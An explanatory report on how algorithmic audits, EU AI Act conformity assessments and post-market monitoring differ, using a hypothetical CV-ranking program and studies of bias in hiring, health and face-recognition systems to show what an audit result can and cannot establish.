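# Algorithmic Audits, Conformity Assessment and Post-Market Monitoring: What Each Establishes and When One Can Replace Another

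## Three ways to check an automated system

An automated system is a computer program that makes or prepares decisions that people would otherwise make, such as who gets a loan or which posts appear first in a feed. Three main methods are used to check whether such a system works as it should. In an audit, an auditor examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a finding or opinion. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets legal requirements, normally before anyone sells or uses it. In post-market monitoring, the maker continually collects and analyses data on how the system performs after release.

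Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applications. It scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description and with records of past hiring. A recruiter looks at the top of the list and decides whom to invite. The recruiter may overrule the ranking, but probably never reads the bottom half when there are several hundred applications for one post. If the employers in the training records mostly hired men, the program may have learned to score women lower, and a rejected applicant has no way of seeing that.

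The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, covers programs like this one. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a job matching and ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters keep their discretion, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A program that only schedules interviews is not classed as high-risk. The Act calls the software company the provider and the employer that uses the program the deployer. An employer that builds a ranking program and uses it under its own name is both.

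### Audit

The word "audit" came to software from two sources, one of which is accounting. Shareholders cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an accountant checks the books against accounting rules for them and signs an opinion. British law first required companies to appoint auditors in 1844. This kind of audit needs a set of rules, access to private records and a formal verdict.

The other direction is the study of discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, where civic groups and researchers worked together to document discrimination. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups needed evidence to persuade people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large paired tests of the housing market. In a paired test, two people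 who match in everything except race ask about the same flat, and researchers compare how the agent treats them. Later researchers used written applications instead of people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented CVs, four to each employer, and varied the details that signalled race. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first papers applying the idea to algorithms to around 2013.

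A paired test needs no permission from the landlord or the employer, and it generally works only because they do not know about it. An accountant conducting an audit, by contrast, has a contract and access to the records. Much of the later argument about what counts as an "audit" goes back to this difference.

Auditors can apply both traditions to the ranking program. An outsider can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name and compare the scores. An auditor who has the vendor's cooperation can also read the code, the training data and the vendor's own test results. Either kind of audit can happen before release or years after it. Whoever designs the audit chooses the criteria, such as equal treatment of men and women or the accuracy that the sales brochure promises. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies,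 adds that the criteria must be set before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

A bad result has automatic consequences only if a law or contract specifies them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites outside investigations of algorithms that led to lawsuits, voluntary moratoriums and redesigned products, but it also warns that a company can ignore its auditors' findings.

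### Conformity assessment

A conformity assessment uses external criteria. ISO/IEC define it generally as a "demonstration that specified requirements (…) are fulfilled", and under EU product law those requirements are legal ones.

The European form of conformity assessment dates from 1985, when the member states stopped trying to agree on detailed technical rules for every kind of product. Instead, legislation sets the essential requirements for a product such as a toy or a machine, technical standards fill in the detail, and the manufacturer shows conformity before sale. The manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that it has done this, and the product may then circulate throughout the EU market. The AI Act applies the same method to software.

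The vendor assesses the ranking program. The Act's 2024 text, on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, prescribes internal control for hiring tools, which means the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. No notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments) takes part. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the Act's list of what the vendor must examine: its quality management system (its written procedures for designing and testing the program), the technical documentation, and whether that documentation matches how it actually developed the program and plans to monitor it. The standard is the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight.

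If the program fails the assessment, the vendor may not lawfully put it on the market until it has fixed the fault. Under internal control, though, the vendor carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company may ever learn of a failure. The program needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the program's intended purpose.

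None of this binds the vendor yet. In 2026, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for hiring tools will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

### Post-market monitoring and market surveillance

Some faults appear only once a product is widely used. The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its maker withdrew it in 1961. Britain responded in 1964 with a scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects of medicines. Since 1984, the United States has required manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries. The rationale for such schemes is that tests before sale involve too few people, over too short a time, to reveal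 everything that matters.

The AI Act takes up this idea by requiring providers to monitor their systems for the systems' whole lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a post-market monitoring system as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. According to the Act's wording in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), the data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still complies.

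The vendor of the ranking program might compare, month by month, how the program scores women and men at each employer, and how often recruiters overrule it. But the employers run the program and hold the applications and hiring decisions. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a study of the Commission's first draft of the Act, note that the user, the provider or someone else may hold the automatic logs, depending on the contract. If the vendor's sales contracts don't give it access to this data, it will have little to monitor.

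When monitoring reveals a fault, the vendor has to correct it. In bad cases, it may have to stop supplying the program (which the Act calls withdrawal) or take copies already in use out of service (recall). It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission page's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking program that puts women at the bottom of the list could cause one without physically hurting anyone.

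In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on the market and enforce the rules. Despite the similar name, it is separate from post-market monitoring, which the vendor does on its own program. A national authority can act whether or not the vendor has noticed anything.

### First, second and third parties

Specialists classify checks by who performs them. The maker performs a first-party check, a customer or another party with an interest in using the product performs a second-party check, and a body independent of both performs a third-party check. For the ranking program, these would be a test by the vendor's engineers, a trial by an employer before it buys, and an examination by an outside laboratory.

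Sources differ on how to classify a consulting firm that the vendor hires to test the program for bias. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the test is still a first-party activity if the firm acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control, but it is a third-party activity if the firm is free of that control and has no interest in using the program. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes all contractors of the developer as second-party auditors and keeps "third-party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the firm as an "external" auditor, because it defines a third-party auditor as one that the audited organisation did not hire. Raji and colleagues would accept the firm as a third party if it is at least ostensibly independent, and they concede that usage varies.

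Sources also disagree about how to classify public authorities. ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers among the second parties because they represent users, while Raji and colleagues give the US Food and Drug Administration, when it examines a medical AI tool, as an example of a third party. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a third party has checked a system unless they also know who hired that party and who could give it orders.

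### What counts as an audit

The three terms overlap because "audit" describes an activity, "conformity assessment" a purpose and "post-market monitoring" a period of time. If the vendor tests the live program every year against the AI Act's requirements and writes up the result, that work arguably falls under all three.

Definitions differ on which term includes the others. ISO/IEC treats an audit as one activity within conformity assessment, alongside testing and inspection. Mökander and colleagues, by contrast, define auditing as any structured process that assesses an entity's past or present behaviour for consistency with principles, regulations or norms, and conclude that the draft AI Act was setting up a Europe-wide system of AI auditing "albeit in other words". On their reading, a conformity assessment by internal control is "more akin to" what the literature calls internal auditing,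 and post-market monitoring adds an audit of impact, meaning the effects of a system's outputs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also use the term broadly, including continuous automated monitoring in the audits they propose for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Brundage and colleagues are much stricter about who does the audit and with what access. They define frontier AI auditing as third-party work with deep access to non-public information, which excludes a company's check on itself and an outside test of the public product. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires formal access to the system, along with a definite outcome such as a pass or a fail. Raji and colleagues allow first-party audits but remark that oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits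 is "not conventionally considered" auditing. That convention is evidently weak, since the same paper uses the word "audit" for Gender Shades, a facial recognition study that it credits to the non-profit Algorithmic Justice League. Vecchione and colleagues found people using "algorithmic audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

There is good reason to reserve the word "audit" for reviews by outsiders, because most people who read that a product has passed an audit will assume that somebody without a stake in the result examined it. Companies can benefit from that assumption. Microsoft's safety framework for its advanced models refers to "independent internal audit", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) could not establish whether this meant a review of AI risks or only of whether staff had followed procedure. Academic usage can be just as unclear.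 *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as an independent evaluation but counts the work of a company's own audit team as one.

The argument for using "audit" in a broad sense is that an internal team may do the same work as an outsider, with better access and early enough to change the design. Writers who prefer a narrow sense also disagree on where to draw the line, some choosing the auditor's contract and others the auditor's access, so readers would have to know which definition applied each time the word appeared.

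The rest of this report uses "audit" in the broad sense, to mean any structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding, whoever carries it out. An "independent audit" is an audit by a party with no stake in the result and no role in building or running the system. "Third-party" is a weaker term than "independent", because a firm that the vendor pays but does not control can carry out a third-party check whether or not its fee gives it a stake in the result. The report still uses the term "internal control", although internal control is also a self-audit by the provider whenever it ends in a reported finding.

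For the ranking program, the three checks compare as follows.

| | Audit | Conformity assessment | Post-market monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | The vendor, an employer or an outsider | The vendor, by internal control | The vendor, partly with employers' data |
| When | At any time | Before release, and again after a substantial modification | Throughout the program's life |
| At what | Scores, code, data or company records, depending on scope and access | Quality management, technical documentation, development process | Performance in actual use |
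| Against which criteria | Those chosen for the audit | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The same requirements, as conditions change |
| What follows from failure | A finding, with legal force only where a law or contract gives it | No lawful release until the vendor fixes the fault | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and a report of any serious incident |

All three checks cost money. A vendor that has passed one will want to know whether it makes the others unnecessary, and so will the employer who relies on the result and the legislator who decides what to require.

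## How an algorithmic audit is designed and what its result shows

Whether a passed audit makes another check unnecessary depends on what the auditor tested. If a vendor advertises its ranking program as fair, that claim can't be tested until someone decides which applicants it covers, what counts as unfair treatment, which version of the program to examine and how large a difference is too large. Those decisions determine much of what the audit's result means.

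### The claim and the criteria

An audit needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Two CVs that differ only in the first name get the same score" or "The program puts women and men in the top 30% of the list at similar rates." A program can satisfy either claim while failing the other. If the women who apply to an employer have fewer years of experience than the men, a program that ignores names may still rank a smaller share of them near the top. Whether that is a fault depends on the criteria, particularly on whether experience matters for the job.

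The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors (2019) examined a commercial program that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed an audit of its cost forecasts. The researchers compared its scores with patients' health, using the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, because the health system had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing that gap would have raised the Black share of the selected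 patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer reproduced the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a trial version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the disparity by 84%.

Laws often leave audit criteria vague. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires yearly outside audits of the largest ones. It also bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested this rule and two others in the first round of reports, from 2024. Facebook's auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had stated. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated the platform's sorting of minors from adults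 "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure.

The auditors also took different approaches to a rule that lets users change how a platform chooses their recommendations. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after the settings were changed, while Facebook's checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors made such admissions, while the other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. A reader who compared only the verdicts would probably conclude that TikTok had behaved worse, but the verdicts may differ because its auditors were more candid.

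The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor doubts, the auditor can conclude "positive with comments". A platform that sets itself an easy benchmark can therefore apparently still pass, though with comments.

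### Processes, models and behaviour in use

The auditor next has to set the scope. An audit of the vendor's *processes* covers its written procedures and whether staff follow them. The auditor reads records, interviews managers, watches staff carry out a procedure and sometimes repeats it. For the ranking program, this can reveal whether engineers tested the last release for bias, who saw the results and whether anyone had the authority to delay the launch. It can also give some idea of how the vendor will treat the next release, which no test of the current program can do. But it does not reveal how the program scores women, since a program can turn out biased or unbiased whether or not the vendor was careful.

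In an audit of a *model*, the auditor sends chosen inputs directly to the model rather than through a product. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen large language models this way. The study used 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked each model whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. In this design, only pairs that get two different answers carry information about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, recommended inviting only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points.

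Because only the name differs, the name must have caused the gap. This is a strong result that takes little effort to obtain. But Gao and colleagues used one fixed instruction and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. A vendor that builds a hiring product on one of these models adds its own instructions, filters and data, and recruiters then decide how to use the ranking. The gap in the product could therefore be larger, smaller or reversed.

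Auditors have three main ways to examine *behaviour in use*. They can send paired applications to the live system, or run automated test accounts that imitate users and record what the system shows them. They can also collect the system's real outputs from company records or volunteers, as Obermeyer and his co-authors did with hospital data. Paired applications and test accounts can isolate a cause, but they use invented people who may not resemble real users or applicants. Collected outputs show what happened to real applicants but seldom why, since real women and men differ in other ways that could explain the result.

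A sound finding at any of these levels can give a false impression of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms of it in frontier AI companies. The auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal version. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company with a well-guarded public interface may leave the model's parameters vulnerable to theft. They conclude that auditors should audit the company as a whole. That seems right for frontier developers, given how many systems each one runs, but an employer choosing a ranking program might reasonably prefer a narrower audit of the one version it will use.

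Scope also determines what access an auditor needs. Paired tests require only black-box access, which is permission to send inputs and see outputs. Other audits rely on existing records. If the vendor never stored the scores that its program gave last year, an auditor cannot retrieve them, even with a right of access. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the features of a system and its maker that make an audit possible, such as logs and traceable data.

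### Sampling and measurement

An auditor can rarely examine every case, so the result depends on which cases are sampled. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, point out that a sample of posts taken before a platform's moderators have acted shows what people upload, while one taken afterwards shows what users see. The later sample leaves out everything the moderators removed, so it cannot reveal wrongful removals. Similarly, if an auditor of a hiring program samples only applications that recruiters opened, the sample leaves out everyone the program ranked at the bottom of the list.

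An average over a good sample can still hide a high error rate for one group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. It used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to compare results by sex and skin tone. The programs were right in 88% to 94% of cases overall, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

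An audit's result also depends on which output the auditor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,484 CVs in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The models estimated a salary for each version, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8% depending on the model and the kind of recruiter it was told to play. The job suggestions tilted only slightly towards management posts for men, so an auditor who had looked only at those would have found less gender bias.

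Auditors also choose how to signal that an applicant is male or female. Keita and colleagues varied the name, title and pronouns, but also the descriptive words, more often calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic". When they gave both versions the same descriptive words, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the measured bias changed with the signal used for the same group.

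Even the order in which candidates are listed can affect an audit's result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five language models rank four candidates at a time. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about as large an effect as any they found for race or sex. An auditor who always listed the men first could mistake this order effect for sexism. Rotating the order avoids the problem.

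### The threshold

Suppose the program selects 120 of 400 applicants in group A and 22 of 100 in group B, which gives selection rates of 30% and 22%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73.

Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact on the group selected at the lower rate. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. The program narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. With 24 selections in group B instead of 22, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

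Two applicants is not many, so the auditor should ask how easily chance could produce the gap. Assume that the program really selects both groups at the same rate. The best estimate of that rate comes from pooling everyone: 142 selected out of 500, or 28.4%. The standard error, which measures how far apart the two groups' rates typically drift by luck alone, is then

√(0.284 × 0.716 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.050, or 5.0 percentage points.

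The observed gap of 8 points is about 1.6 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 11% of the time. Statisticians conventionally want less than 5%, which corresponds to a gap of about two standard errors. The program therefore fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could still be due to chance. With samples of this size, a program that treated both groups identically would fail the rule for one group or the other about one time in five.

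Now take ten times as many applicants, with the same selection rates.

| | 500 applicants | 5,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in group A | 120 of 400 | 1,200 of 4,000 |
| Selected in group B | 22 of 100 | 220 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Standard error of the gap | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Chance of such a gap if the true rates are equal | About 11% | Less than one in a million |
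| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.49 to 1.09 | 0.65 to 0.83 |

With 5,000 applicants, the standard error shrinks by a factor of the square root of ten, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference in selection rates. The ratio is unchanged, and its confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, still reaches slightly above 0.80. So the sample is large enough to show that the program selects the groups at different rates, but not quite large enough to show that the true ratio is below four fifths.

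The two tests can also disagree the other way round. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 30% and 29%, the ratio is 0.97, which passes easily, but the gap is nearly five standard errors and means 1,000 fewer people get an interview. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. An auditor should therefore report the ratio and the uncertainty together. If a vendor had to pass only a significance test, it could improve its chances by testing fewer applicants.

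These calculations don't show why the rates differ. Group B may have had weaker applications, or the program may have scored equally good ones lower. To distinguish between these explanations, the auditor needs paired CVs, or at least data on applicants' qualifications.

### When the auditor finds nothing

Suppose the auditor submits 300 pairs of CVs and the program treats both CVs in each pair the same. If the program's failure rate, the share of pairs it treats unequally, is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

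Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent tests without a failure. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) A program that passes all 300 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%. If it scores 200,000 applications a year, it would mishandle 2,000 people. The auditor would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

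The tests have to be independent. Three hundred variations on a dozen CVs are much less informative than 300 separate CVs, because a fault that affects only nurses' applications will never show up if none of the dozen is a nurse's. The tests also have to resemble the applications employers receive, or the 1% figure will apply to some other population.

Comparisons between groups need similar care. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to their five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. To check whether their method could detect a disparity, they added artificial ones to the triage rankings. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. For the hiring rankings, they also ran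 an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses the smallest disparity that would matter and tests whether the data can rule it out. They ruled out a penalty as large as one found in earlier research. The lending and triage data were too imprecise for them to do the same.

That is much better evidence than a statement that the auditor found no significant difference, which an auditor can always get by collecting too little data. Too little data can also cause the opposite mistake. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues sketch a test of whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. They propose to conclude that it does unless minors see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. With a small enough sample, a platform that obeyed the law would fail this test because the difference would not be statistically significant.

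### Test accounts on TikTok

Some of the same researchers later ran a test of this kind, in December 2025, using pairs of automated TikTok accounts (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026, *The DSA's Blind Spot*). In each pair, one account posed as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old of the same sex, with the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their software labelled its videos badly. The accounts connected through Germany and spent a day searching for videos on their topic, watching them to the end and liking them. Then each account watched its feed for an hour a day for ten days, at the same time as its partner.

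A separate AI model sorted the 7,095 videos shown to the accounts by type. Formal advertisements are videos that an advertiser pays TikTok to show. Other promotions, such as a video that a brand pays an influencer to make, may or may not be labelled. Two of the researchers checked 113 of the classifications by hand and agreed with about 90% of them. To measure profiling, the team took the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracted the share of advertisements on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests.

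For formal advertisements, the adults' difference was 10 to 16 percentage points. The minors saw 28 such advertisements in total, compared with 515 for the adults, and the researchers found no consistent profiling. They concluded that TikTok formally complies with the DSA's ban. For the other promotions, the minors' difference was 84 to 93 points.

The finding of compliance is the weaker of the two. Of the 28 formal advertisements, 21 went to the beauty account, 7 to the gaming account and none to the fitness account. Three of the 7 shown to the gaming account were about gaming, compared with 2 of the 21 shown to the beauty account. The researchers mark this difference as statistically significant, but they also call the numbers too small for a reliable inference. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a probability of about 8% that a split at least this uneven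 would arise by chance. The data therefore show that the minors saw few formal advertisements, but provide little evidence on whether TikTok had personalised them.

Of the 237 videos with other promotions, 217 matched the account's interest, too many for labelling errors to explain. The interpretation is less certain, because an account that likes beauty videos will get more of them, including some promotions, so the high match may reflect the ordinary feed rather than separate ad targeting. These promotions fall outside the DSA's ban because its definition of an advertisement covers only what someone pays the platform to show. TikTok passes on the legal criterion, as far as 28 advertisements can show, but clearly fails on the one the researchers would prefer, which covers anything with a commercial purpose. A review of TikTok's advertising settings alone would probably have missed this failure,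 because the promotions do not pass through the advertising system.

### The opinion and its level of assurance

The auditor concludes with an opinion, whose wording depends on how much work the auditor has done. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard that the DSA's first auditors used, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the opinion in positive form, for example that the vendor tested every release for bias as its policy requires. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and states the opinion in negative form, for example that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the vendor had failed to do this testing.

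The two sentences mean different things, because an auditor who looks at less will also have less come to their attention. Under the standard, limited assurance can also range from just above a level that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance.

The DSA's audit rules require reasonable assurance, which they define as "high but not absolute". They divide the risk of a wrong opinion into the risks that the service breaks the rule, that the company's safeguards miss the problem, and that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors traditionally multiply the three. If an auditor puts the first at 40% and the second at 50%, and wants an overall risk of no more than 5%, the tests can miss a problem at most 25% of the time. The auditor must judge these percentages, as neither the standard nor the EU rules prescribe any. An assurance level therefore differs from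 the 95% confidence in the calculations above, which covers only chance variation in the sample and does not account for forged records or a badly chosen criterion.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of auditing for frontier developers. The lowest is an audit of a single system over a few weeks or months, which they considered feasible in January 2026. The highest is continuous verification designed to detect a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. They warn that audits at the two lowest levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

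### What people conclude from a pass

When a vendor announces that its ranking program has passed an audit, people may draw any of four conclusions from the news.

The weakest conclusion an algorithmic audit can support is that the documents exist. For example, the auditor asked for a bias-testing policy and a test report, and the vendor produced them. An audit of processes can establish this in an afternoon, but the finding does not show that anyone still consults the policy.

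A stronger conclusion is that *the process was followed*. To support it, the auditor must trace some releases, preferably chosen at random, through the logs, or repeat the vendor's test and check whether the results match. This shows that the engineers tested for bias when they were supposed to, but not that their test was any good.

The third conclusion is that *the measured property held on the sample*. An audit might find, for example, that the impact ratio for women was above 0.80 among 5,000 applicants to six employers in March. Only a test of the model or its behaviour supports this conclusion, and a vendor with no paperwork could pass such a test. The conclusion applies only to that property, those employers and that version of the program.

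Most people want to know whether the system is safe in use. To conclude that it is, an auditor needs grounds to believe that the sample resembles the places where employers will use the program, that the vendor has not changed anything important since the tests, and that the tests covered the harms that matter. A test for sex bias does not show how the program treats applicants over fifty, or what happens when a recruiter reads only the first ten names. No single audit can establish all of this, but an auditor can make a reasonable case by combining evidence on processes, the model and its use. The auditor will need to update that case as the program changes.

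Each of the four conclusions needs its own evidence, however strong the results on the others. An employer that sees only "passed" in an announcement cannot tell which of the four it can rely on.

### Follow-up

According to Sekwenz and colleagues, if auditors find deficiencies under the DSA, the platform must take corrective measures, document them in an audit implementation report, and then undergo another evaluation. An outside researcher cannot require any of this but can test the program again later.

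After all three companies in *Gender Shades* released new versions of their programs, *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested them on the same portraits. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. The study also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, which suggests that publicity about three companies had done little to make the others fix the same fault. Because the retest used portraits that were already known, it cannot show how much the three programs had improved on other faces. Measuring that would have required new photographs.

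## The view that a conformity assessment before sale is enough

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their facial analysis programs after outsiders published the error rates. Many legislators and manufacturers would prefer makers to find such faults before selling a product. On this view, a conformity assessment before sale provides most of the checking a product needs, the maker can usually carry it out, and an independent audit adds cost and delay for little extra safety.

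Few people argue that a conformity assessment before sale is enough on its own. Even the EU's AI Act, which relies heavily on such assessments, requires providers to monitor their systems afterwards. But for hiring software and most other high-risk systems, the Act does not require an outsider to examine the system before release, and the Act's supporters have serious reasons for that choice.

### The case for it

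The maker of a system knows it best. The vendor of the ranking program, for example, knows which occupations are rare in its training data, which earlier versions it abandoned and what customers have complained about. An outside auditor without this knowledge might submit 300 pairs of CVs that include no nurses. An engineer who knew that the training data contained hardly any nurses would test nurses' CVs first.

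Faults are also cheapest to fix before sale. The hospital program that Obermeyer and his co-authors examined predicted patients' costs instead of their health. During design, a company can correct this with some new data and a few weeks' work. After release, it has to replace the program at every hospital, and patients will already have missed care that they can't get back.

There is also a shortage of competent outside assessors. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* reproduces the legislators' explanation of their choice. They accepted that complex, risky AI systems call for a proper third-party procedure, but limited its use "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers had their experience in product safety and AI poses different kinds of risk. If the law had required outside approval before enough qualified assessors existed, useful products would have been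 delayed, or inexperienced assessors would have approved them without proper scrutiny.

Finally, self-assessment makes it clear who is responsible. The provider signs a declaration that its system complies, and can be fined if the declaration is false. For breaches of a provider's main duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a third party had certified the system, the provider could try to blame the certifier.

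### From risk management to registration

The vendor of the ranking program first has to decide whether the Act's high-risk rules apply. A provider can exempt a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses if the system poses no significant risk and meets a condition such as performing only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, notes that this exemption never covers systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling, so the vendor must go through the full procedure.

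It begins with *risk management*. The vendor lists how the program could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The list might include lower scores for women, applicants over fifty and people with career gaps, as well as recruiters who read only the first ten names. The vendor estimates how likely and serious each risk is, takes measures against it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor must test the program against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

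*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and OneTrust, lists six further requirements for the system: data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity.

The *technical documentation* records what the program is for, which design choices the vendor made and why, where the training data came from, how the vendor tested the program and what the tests found. The vendor can also describe planned changes there, such as letting the program keep learning from new hiring decisions. If the vendor assesses the effects in advance, those changes will not count as a substantial modification or require a new assessment.

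The *quality management system* covers the whole company, not just the one program described in the documentation. It includes procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reports and the monitoring plan, and defines which managers are accountable for what. A sensible vendor would set it up first, since it governs how staff do everything else.

The vendor can now carry out the assessment by internal control. *Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out three checks. The vendor's quality manager, for example, would first check the company's procedures, then whether the program as documented meets each requirement, and finally whether the program's development and monitoring plan match the documentation. If the documentation says that engineers tested every release for sex bias, she should look for the test logs.

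Annex VI does not specify how many releases she should check, whether she should repeat any test, or how independent she must be from the team that built the program. A manager could make the same declaration after a thorough internal audit or after an afternoon spent carelessly filling in a checklist.

In the *declaration of conformity*, the vendor identifies the program, states under its sole responsibility that the program complies, and lists any harmonised standards it has used. A named person signs the declaration, and the vendor keeps it and the technical documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them. The vendor then applies the *CE marking*, which can be digital for software.

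The last step before sale is *registration* in an EU database. For a hiring program, the public entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, which must state the program's accuracy. The technical documentation stays with the vendor, so an employer can look up what the vendor declares but generally not the tests behind it.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

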